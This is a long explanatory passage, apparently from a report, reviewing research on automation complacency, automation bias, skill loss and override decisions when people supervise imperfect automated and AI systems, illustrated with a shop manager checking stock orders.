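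Explanations can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the system's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation, while their confidence increased. They knew the system had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have scored higher by accepting every answer.

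Professional pilots whom Zhang interviewed did not want to trust an AI system blindly, but they also did not want to question each recommendation, which they said would burden them more than it helped. Zhang suggests supporting the earlier steps of a decision and introducing any recommendation near the end. For example, the shop manager could start at 16:00 with a short list of closures, local events, missing stock counts and unusual sales before opening the flagged orders.

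## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

The manager's list of closures and missing stock counts helps only on evenings when she reads it. Suppose she reads it closely in her first month and finds almost nothing wrong. By the third month she may only glance at it while answering email, and one evening she misses the closed office. Researchers have studied this pattern mainly in cockpits and clinics, and they distinguish checking the system too little from giving its advice too much weight.

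### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little. Automation bias is following its recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Suppose a shop reports that the office next door has closed, but the system still recommends 25 sandwiches. If the manager never opens the order, she may be complacent. If she opens it, reads the shop's message and leaves the order at 25 because she thinks the system has probably allowed for the closure, she is showing automation bias.

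The resulting errors also come in two kinds. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka defines an omission error as a failure to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The two usually look different in a cockpit, because the pilot does nothing in an omission error and presses the wrong button in a commission error. With an on-the-loop system they look the same, because either way the manager changes nothing and a bad order goes out at 18:00. The chain can tell them apart only if it records which orders she opened.

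### Attention and competing tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a computer flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed at one level, low or high, for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

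After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. When watching for failures was their only task, however, people detected them very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

The constant group included people with a consistently poor routine, so a bad system does not necessarily keep people alert. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes another study in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, but even then they caught fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

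Parasuraman and Manzey argue in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. The person tends to attend to the manual tasks, since these go wrong as soon as they are neglected. The automated task usually goes fine when nobody watches it, so experience gives the person little reason to return to it. Parasuraman and Manzey also argue that automation bias depends on similar processes of attention, and that both complacency and bias vary with the person, the situation and the system.

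Eye-tracking studies support this account. Merritt and colleagues cite several in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. In two other studies, moving that display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem. A bigger panel of flags would probably not help the shop manager much either, if she has suppliers to phone between 16:00 and 18:00.

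People's attitudes may also affect how often they check. When Merritt and colleagues surveyed 475 online workers, views on monitoring automation predicted how often people said they would check it in imagined situations, but views on using automation to lighten their workload did not. Both the attitudes and the checking were self-reported, and people may not check as often as they say they would.

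The experiments suggest two remedies. One is to vary the system's reliability, but the chain can hardly make its forecasts worse just to keep the manager attentive. Planting errors and removing them before 18:00 might have a similar effect with less harm. The other remedy is to give her nothing else to do while she reviews orders. This is easier to arrange, but the experimental sessions lasted only 30 minutes, so they are weak evidence about whether her attention would last for two hours.

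The 2010 review concludes that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

### What an imperfect aid adds and takes away

Skitka's first study measured the benefit and harm of an aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

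The table shows the average number of correct responses. The unaided score for the six wrong instructions follows by subtraction from the totals.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Missed the event | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

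The aid improved overall performance, even though people followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Each event it handled correctly added about 0.13 correct responses, and each one it got wrong removed about 0.52. If people behaved the same way, the aid would stop helping once it failed on about 20% of events. In the experiment it failed on 12%.

Participants thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain why they followed it. People who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). Those who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong seem to have made fewer (−0.44), although Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship.

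The second study tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither having a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made a significant difference to either kind of error. Telling people that they must verify did not help significantly either. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to prevent them reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with normal training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

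A specific warning removed about a third of the commission errors, which qualifies the 2010 review's claim about training. The warning helped only with these errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to verify, whereas nothing appears on the screen to prompt them when the aid misses an event. Training might therefore help the shop manager question a flagged order but not catch the bad orders that the flagger missed.

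### Radiologists and wrong advice

Professionals are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard classification of breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

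| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the publisher's press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). So experience reduces the effect of wrong advice, but much of the effect remains. Five people are too few to show how large the reduction is.

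The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in clinics. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that nothing was at stake for patients in the experiment. The radiologists also never read these mammograms without suggestions, so they might have made some of the errors anyway. In a later study from Milan, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in only about a third of cases.

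In *Automation bias in action*, a British study, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged the mammograms alone, and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for 60 cases. On cancers that the tool missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they used the tool.

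The readers' eye movements on those cases changed much less. Readers made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. They may have kept looking but taken the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer, which would be closer to automation bias than to complacency. But these averages don't show how long anyone looked at the cancer itself.

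Readers coped better with false marks. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21% unaided. A reader can inspect a marked area in a few seconds but must search all of an unmarked image. The shop manager has the same difficulty with the thousands of unflagged orders.

Some of what researchers call automation bias may be how people treat advice from any source they consider competent. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and the advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. Skitka concluded that automation bias is specific to automated settings, because unaided students missed so few of the same events, but she compared advice from a machine with no advice, not with advice from a person.

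A system can have these effects and still bring a large overall benefit. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while the standard method, in which two people read each image, found 5.0.

### When rare checking is the right choice

When errors are rare and each check takes time, leaving most recommendations unchecked can be the best policy, so a supervisor who rarely checks isn't necessarily complacent. Merritt and colleagues accept that moving attention to manual tasks may be rational if the automated system is very reliable.

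Let p be the chance that an order is wrong, d the chance that the manager recognises this if she checks, L the loss she prevents by correcting it, and c the cost of her time. Leaving aside right orders that she changes by mistake, a check pays for itself when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

At £30 an hour, a two-minute check costs £1. Suppose a reviewer recognises half of the wrong orders she sees, and correcting one saves £20. If 1% of orders are wrong, the average check saves only 10p. Among the flagged orders, of which 14% are wrong, it saves £1.40. She should check orders with more than a 10% chance of being wrong and leave the rest unchecked, even though some wrong orders will get through.

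Her missed errors would then not be evidence of complacency. Merritt and colleagues call it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from the errors people miss. They describe an alternative proposal, which is to compare how often people check with how often they should.

However, this calculation omits the information that a check provides about p. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 400 Friday lunch orders become too large and each wastes £20. The loss is £8,000 every Friday until somebody notices. Checking 40 random orders an evening costs £14,600 a year. If two such changes happen each year and random checks reveal each one a Friday sooner, they save £16,000. A manager who stops random checks because they rarely find anything is then checking too little, even though nearly every check loses money.

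To find out whether real supervisors are complacent or making a sensible trade-off, the chain could tell its managers the true error rate, vary the stakes and the time each check takes, and record which orders they open. If they are making a sensible trade-off, they are likely to open more orders when errors become more expensive or checks become quicker, and to keep checking at the same rate when nothing changes. If they are complacent, they are likely to check less as the months pass, even though the error rate and the stakes stay the same, and to check too little even when a check takes only a few seconds.

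The existing experiments don't settle whether people stop checking as a sensible trade-off or through a failure of attention. Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 results fit both accounts, because someone whose system alternates between good and bad spells has a sound reason to keep checking. Skitka's first study is harder to explain as a sensible trade-off. Checking took only a glance at another part of the screen, and students doing the same tasks without the aid caught 97% of the events that it missed. The aided students were no better with the joystick, so there is no sign that they used the saved attention there. Still, they were students earning course credit, who lost nothing when they missed an event. Some of their inattention looks like a real failure, but only an experiment with real stakes could show how much of it would persist on the job.

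### The ironies of automation and the loss of skill

Even a supervisor who checks at the right rate may gradually become worse at recognising errors. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote that after automation, an industrial operator still has to monitor the system, and to take over or call someone more experienced when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault.

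Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes the two ironies with which Lisanne Bainbridge began. The first is that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but designers' own errors are a major source of trouble. The second is that a designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate.

Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator may become inexperienced after a long spell of monitoring. Yet operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than ordinary work did. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary that shares its title with Bainbridge's paper, reproduces a passage in which Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. This seems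 to conflict with the efficient monitoring in the single-task version of the 1993 experiment, though those sessions were short.

The shop manager learned what a sensible milk order looks like by writing thousands of them, but her successor may not have to write one until the system breaks down.

Good evidence of lost skill is scarce. Sánchez's search found only one study that measured it directly, at four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. It covered 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, when they were using AI for other procedures, the figure was 22.4%. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI's prompts, but the study had no comparison group, so seasonal changes or a different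 mix of patients could also explain the decline.

To maintain her ability to judge orders, the manager could write 20 each week before she sees the system's figures, which would take about 40 minutes at two minutes each. This would also give the chain a record of how accurate she is alone. She should practise on some past evenings when the system failed, because ordinary orders won't prepare her for unusual ones. Practice doesn't ensure that she opens the right orders, so she also needs time without competing tasks.

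### AI agents and physicians using language models

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a user's behalf. They summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent can produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. Many agents ask for permission as they work, and users who get repeated requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading them closely. Their approval then no longer works as a check, as when a manager routinely approves a list without reading it.

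Mitchell and colleagues also describe experienced programmers who assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. These assumptions save a lot of time and are often right, which makes them hard to give up.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent carries out a long plan, and the user must follow its actions as they happen. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people's habits to catch up. The argument about workload is convincing, but the claim of lasting harm is less secure, because much of the evidence about agents comes from users' own accounts, and most of the rest comes from studies of other kinds of automation.

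The paper proposes regular work without AI, enforced breaks, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. It also suggests letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, which would mean fewer requests for approval. These proposals draw on earlier research, and the paper doesn't test them. It also doesn't discuss a drawback of rotation. A manager who sees the lunch orders only one week in four will stay more alert, but may take longer to notice that Friday orders have changed.

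Two randomised trials tested AI-trained physicians who used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Those who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases, or about 28 points on the three with errors if the other three were unaffected. Errors evidently still misled physicians who had taken the course, but the trial can't show whether the course helped because all of them had taken it.

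In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a nudge, a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious, deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The researchers produced each rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

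This is encouraging, but the traffic light gave physicians a second opinion on each case. They may have scored higher because they had better information, even if they checked no more than before. The results also don't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure. And errors occurred in half of the cases, far more often than they would in ordinary use, where most red lights might be false alarms.

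The equivalent for stock orders would be to have three other forecasting models rate each recommendation. If they had all learned from the same till records, they would probably all be wrong about the shop next to the closed office, and the manager would see a green light beside an order for far too many sandwiches.

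## Whether supervisors notice that a system has got worse

A manager who misses one bad order may still notice, over several weeks, that bad orders have become more common. She can then ask the developers to retrain the system, and check more orders until they do. But people can override many wrong recommendations without realising that the system has got worse, so it helps to measure separately how often they override wrong recommendations and whether they notice the decline.

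### Physicians and a failing system

Schlicker and colleagues designed their heart-sound experiment to test whether physicians would detect a decline. The 48 participants heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right in 90% of cases in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In that last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

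Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The system was always wrong in the last block, so they must have rejected 58% of its recommendations. Yet only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) later mentioned, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported lower reliability.

To test cognitive forcing, half of the participants answered before seeing the recommendation. This is meant to make people examine the evidence first, so that a recommendation can refine their judgment but not replace it. Answering first didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

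Schlicker and colleagues' tentative explanation is that the 96% figure may have led participants to doubt themselves more than the system. Among participants who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers had dropped by the third block, although the accuracy of those answers had not declined significantly. Trust in the system did not drop clearly until the fourth block.

This mistake is easy to make. The published procedure includes no feedback after each case, so participants could judge the system only by how often it disagreed with them. Suppose, for example, that a physician working alone is right 80% of the time, and that the physician's errors are independent of the system's.

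| System's reliability | Expected disagreements in ten cases |
| --- | --- |
| 96% (the figure participants heard) | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 |

A physician who believes the 96% figure and disagrees with the system in 44% of cases should conclude that his or her own accuracy has fallen to about 57%. That conclusion is wrong but not absurd, whereas in the last block the same reasoning gives an accuracy of 17%, which is far worse than guessing and should make anyone suspect the system or the recordings.

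The experiment has several limitations. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the fall in accuracy, though this is unlikely because the accuracy of unaided answers stayed steady. The system declined abruptly, within 40 cases, while a real one might decline over months. The results for the last block are the hardest to interpret, because either the wrong recommendations or the mismatched sounds and images could have caused them. Finally, 46% of the participants had no professional experience.

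### Answering first, and getting feedback

Cognitive forcing didn't make people notice changes in a simpler task either. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 online workers whether images contained more blue or more orange, when the split was 51 to 49. The workers answered before seeing a system's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over 300 images, the system's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half the workers and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest.

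In both groups, workers' ratings of their trust in the system and of their own ability stayed flat, but their final accuracy rose and fell with the system's. As the system got worse, workers who disagreed with it switched to its answer less often, by about three percentage points per block of 50 images, though this decline was not statistically significant on its own.

These workers never learned which answers were right. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave another 80 people the right answer after every image and paid them according to their accuracy. The participants' trust ratings still didn't follow the system's reliability. People who started with a reliable system reported more trust throughout, even though its recommendations were no better than chance by the end.

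Accuracy again followed the system's reliability, which Holland and Neyedli interpret as a sign of complacency. This is weak evidence, because the task was so hard that even someone who adjusted perfectly would do worse when the advice got worse. The flat trust ratings are stronger evidence, although "I can trust the automated system" is a vague statement to rate.

### How people learn a system's reliability

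People adjust their judgement of a system's reliability when researchers ask for a number instead of a feeling. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships on a map into six types. For each ship, a student gave an answer, saw an automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer. The student also estimated the probability that the system's next classification would be correct.

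The system's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment, it started at 90% or 60% and moved to 75% after 40 ships. In another, it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, or stayed at 75%. In the last, it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then recovered. Average estimates moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The latest success or failure also had a large influence on the next estimate, a strong recency effect.

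Strickland and colleagues compared eight models of how each student might have formed these estimates. For 83% of students, one of the eight fitted clearly better than the rest. The last column of the table shows the largest share of those students that each model fitted best in any of the eight conditions, with two similar memory models combined.

| Model | How the person estimates reliability | Largest share |
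| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-speed delta rule | Keeps a slow and a fast running estimate, and uses the fast one when they differ a lot | 48% |
| No updating | Keeps the same estimate throughout | 47% |
| Memory sampling | Recalls one recent case, or sometimes an average of past cases | 43% |
| Step change | Keeps an estimate until it seems clearly wrong, then revises it | 37% |
| Delta rule | Moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result | 22% |
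| Equal weights | Counts all past cases equally, however old | 9% |
| Pattern matching | Recalls what followed similar runs of successes and failures | 4% |

The two-speed delta rule fitted best overall in seven of the eight conditions, and also in the eighth when the researchers left out one student with unusual answers. The "no updating" model did best when reliability fell only from 90% to 70% and soon recovered. In that condition, it was the best fit for nearly half of the students who had a clear best-fitting model, even though they were told the right answer after every ship.

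The ordinary delta rule is exponential discounting written in another form:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + a(x-r)$$

where r is the current estimate, x is 1 if the latest recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a is the learning rate. With r = 0.90 and a = 0.05, one wrong recommendation lowers the estimate to 0.855, and a right one then raises it to 0.862. If the true reliability falls from $r_0$ to R, the expected estimate after n checked cases is

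$$R + (r_0-R)(1-a)^n$$

The next table is for a fall from 90% to 50%. It assumes that the supervisor checks one recommendation in ten and learns whether it was right.

| Checked cases | Recommendations made | Estimate, a = 0.03 | Estimate, a = 0.05 | Estimate, a = 0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 50 | 84% | 81% | 55% |
| 14 | 140 | 76% | 70% | 50% |
| 30 | 300 | 66% | 59% | 50% |
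| 60 | 600 | 56% | 52% | 50% |

With a learning rate of 0.05, the estimate is halfway to the truth after about 14 checked cases, or 140 recommendations. Someone who counted all past cases equally would take far longer. If 900 of the first 1,000 checked recommendations were right, that person would need another 1,000 checks before their estimate fell to 70%.

In the two-speed version, students who began with the 90% reliable system had average learning rates of 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and they switched to the fast estimate when the two estimates differed by more than 31 percentage points. Suppose a supervisor who learns this way starts with both estimates at 90%. After one error the slow estimate is 87% and the fast one 59%. The gap is slightly too small for a switch, so the supervisor says 87%. After a second error in a row the estimates are 85% and 38%, and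 the supervisor says 38%. If the next recommendation is right, the estimates move close enough for the supervisor to go back to 85%, so one success can restore most of the trust lost after two errors.

A faster learning rate makes the estimate noisier, just as a short averaging window does. If reliability stays at 90%, the estimate's typical random deviation is about 5 percentage points with a = 0.05, but 14 points with a = 0.35. The manager's task is harder still because her system's reliability fell only from 98% to 94% on the drifted Fridays. Even with a = 0.05, that fall is less than twice the typical random deviation of about 2 points.

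Her checks aren't a fair sample of orders either. If she opens only flagged orders, she learns only how reliable the system is on those. The 400 oversized lunch orders looked normal, so few would have been flagged, and her estimate of the system's reliability might not change. She also gets feedback later than the students did. Strickland and colleagues add that people with several tasks may stop updating their estimates when they are busy.

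People who lower their estimate of a system's reliability don't necessarily override it more often. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, the original report of two of the ship experiments, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) found that people tended to accept advice when they thought the system was more reliable than they were. If people's confidence in themselves falls along with their estimate of the system, as may have happened with the heart sounds, they may keep accepting its recommendations. A period of low reliability also lowered people's estimates even after the system recovered, and made their acceptance of advice match those estimates less closely.

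People may not fully adjust even when a system suddenly gets much worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a chess study in which the quality of AI advice dropped abruptly. The share of good moves fell from 69.6% to 20.8%, then recovered to only 32.8%, and 8.3% of players regained 90% of their earlier level. The study followed players for only ten trials after the drop, so they might have recovered further.

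### Call workers and miscalculated risk scores

People at a real child-welfare hotline handled wrong scores better. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that gives most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. A call worker decides whether the county should investigate. When the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is very high, the tool marks the call for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a superior's approval to drop it.

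A software fault made some database queries return zeros, so many scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. These choices look sound, because more than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls.

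Workers also overrode the tool more often when it had marked a call for mandatory investigation by mistake. They investigated 57% of those calls, compared with 66% of all calls marked for mandatory investigation.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), reanalysed the data using regression, which compares similar calls. They covered 10,946 calls made after the tool was introduced. The displayed score was too low for 53% of them, too high for 24% and correct for 22%, though most errors were small. The tool failed to mark 1,958 calls that should have had a mandatory mark, but workers investigated about the same share of these as of the correctly marked calls. This is strong evidence that a low score did not make them overlook dangerous cases.

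The evidence on mistaken marks is much weaker because it comes from only 41 calls. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these calls than similar unmarked ones, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to help for the family. Neither result met the researchers' 1% threshold for statistical significance, but together they may be signs of automation bias. Such bias would be compatible with the 2020 finding, since workers could have overridden mistaken marks more often than correct ones but still too rarely.

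The fault was not random, which complicates the comparison. Calls with scores that were too low were riskier than even their corrected scores implied, so workers may have been responding partly to dangers that the tool would have missed even without the fault. They still had to use information beyond the score to do this, but it doesn't show that they recognised a calculation error.

Neither paper indicates that workers noticed the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. They also warn that a convenient summary of the inputs might have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

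Workers can also avoid acting on wrong scores by giving little weight to any score they disagree with. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports, some with a risk score and some without. The teams discounted middling scores and scores that differed from their own assessment. They attributed the differences to the tool's emphasis on past records and its lack of context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

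This habit protects people from bad scores but loses them the benefit of good ones. In Liu's study of judgments about art, people who coped better with wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. The habit can't fully explain the results in Allegheny County, where decisions matched the corrected scores more closely after the tool was introduced. The share of calls investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that qualified for a mandatory mark, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

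### Why the call workers did better

The most convincing explanation is that the call workers had independent information. They heard each caller's account and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The physicians had only the heart recording, its image and a few facts about the patient. That was enough evidence to do better than the failing system, but they had no other source to check when they doubted themselves.

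The default may matter too, but these studies can't show how much. The physicians and the call workers were in the loop because they had to decide every case. The mandatory mark came closest to a default because workers needed approval to override it, and the hint of automation bias came from calls marked by mistake. The shop manager faces a stronger default, since an order goes out even if she never looks at it. The call workers' success with unmarked calls is therefore only limited evidence that she would catch wrong orders.

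Feedback probably doesn't explain the difference. The physicians apparently received none, but neither paper on Allegheny County describes regular feedback to call workers, and the county could check outcomes only for the calls it investigated. Other differences may have contributed. The physicians saw a direct answer from a system they believed to be 96% accurate, while the call workers saw a score they were supposed to weigh against other evidence. An experiment would have to vary these features one at a time to separate their effects.

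An organisation can sometimes detect a decline that none of its supervisors has noticed if it counts how often they disagree with the system. If the 24 physicians who answered first were each right 80% of the time, they would have disagreed with the system about 62 times in the first block and 106 times in the second. A single physician would have seen an increase from roughly three to four, which could easily be due to chance. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, for this sort of reason, that hospitals and developers should monitor systems across many cases.

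The chain could do something similar with the 20 orders a week that the manager writes before seeing the system's figures, especially if several managers did the same. Unlike automatic drift detection, a count of disagreements would reflect what managers had learned from phone calls to the shops. A rise in disagreements wouldn't show whether the managers or the system had got worse, but for sandwiches the next day's sales usually would.

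## When a supervisor should override

Noticing that a system has got worse helps only if the manager then changes the right orders. She should override a recommendation when the expected loss from letting it stand is greater than the expected loss from changing it, including the time and expense of making the change, such as a call to the supplier. The time she has already spent checking the order doesn't count.

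### Who is probably right

Suppose a shop needs either a full or a half order of sandwiches. The system recommends a full order and the manager thinks half is enough. The system is right with probability p and she is right with probability q. Assume that their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. Since they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the manager is

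$$\pi = \frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p)+p(1-q)}$$

If she is right 80% of the time, the results are:

| System's reliability p | Chance that the manager is right when they disagree |
| --- | --- |
| 98% | 8% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 80% |

If wrongly accepting a recommendation is as harmful as wrongly overriding it, and intervening has negligible drawbacks of its own, the supervisor should accept the recommendation when the system is 90% accurate and override it when the system is 60% accurate, although the disagreement looks the same to her in both cases. If the system's accuracy has drifted to 60% and she still believes it is 90%, she will defer to the system even though she is right in nearly three-quarters of their disagreements.

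If the supervisor knows more about some orders than others, q should be her accuracy on orders like the one in question, not her overall record. If she is right 99% of the time about shops that have just phoned her, π is 92% for those shops even when p is 90%.

Unequal stakes can reverse the answer. Let A be the loss if a wrong recommendation stands, B the loss if she changes a right one, and c the cost of intervening. She should override when πA > (1−π)B + c, or

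$$\pi > \frac{B+c}{A+B}$$

If an unnecessary full order wastes £60, a half order that runs out loses £20 and a change costs £1, the threshold for overriding is 26%. The supervisor should then override even at p = 90%, when she is probably wrong. If the £60 and £20 are swapped, the threshold is 76%, and she should leave the order alone even at p = 60%. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) derive the same formula for the threshold, but without the cost of intervening, for a manager deciding whether to hire someone.

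When the system and the supervisor tend to make the same errors, the case for following the more accurate of the two in a disagreement is stronger. If the system is right 90% of the time (p) and the supervisor 80% (q), independent errors would make both wrong in 2% of cases, and she would be right in 31% of disagreements. If both are wrong in 8% of cases, perhaps because she learned the job from the system's forecasts, she is right in only 14% of disagreements. Agreement is also less reassuring, because the two are right in 91% of the cases where they agree instead of 97%.

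Most stock orders are quantities, so the manager can also average her forecast with the system's, weighting them as the Kalman filter does for shelf counts. If her typical error is twice the system's, and the errors are independent and centred on zero, her forecast should get a fifth of the weight. People seem to be bad at adjusting these weights from case to case. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own information was valuable, and too little when it wasn't.

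### Three good reasons to override

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of information that a formula lacks. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. His doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction, because the formula has no input for broken legs and the injury almost certainly rules out the trip.

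The closed office next to a shop is a broken-leg cue for the sandwich forecast. A vague feeling that an order looks large is much weaker evidence. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 orders are wrong, and such a feeling makes the manager doubt half of the wrong orders and a tenth of the right ones. She then doubts 100 wrong orders and 980 right ones, so her doubt is justified 9% of the time. If shops phone to report a problem with 20 of the wrong orders and two of the right ones, a call is justified 91% of the time.

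A supervisor also needs to know what the system has already taken into account. If she cuts an order because rain is forecast and fewer people go out for lunch in the rain, she may be counting the rain twice.

People tend to see reasons to override a formula where there aren't any. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes a study in which 14 counsellors predicted students' grades. Eleven were less accurate than a statistical formula, and the other three were not significantly more accurate. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction, they still tended to do worse than the formula alone, although this result was of borderline significance.

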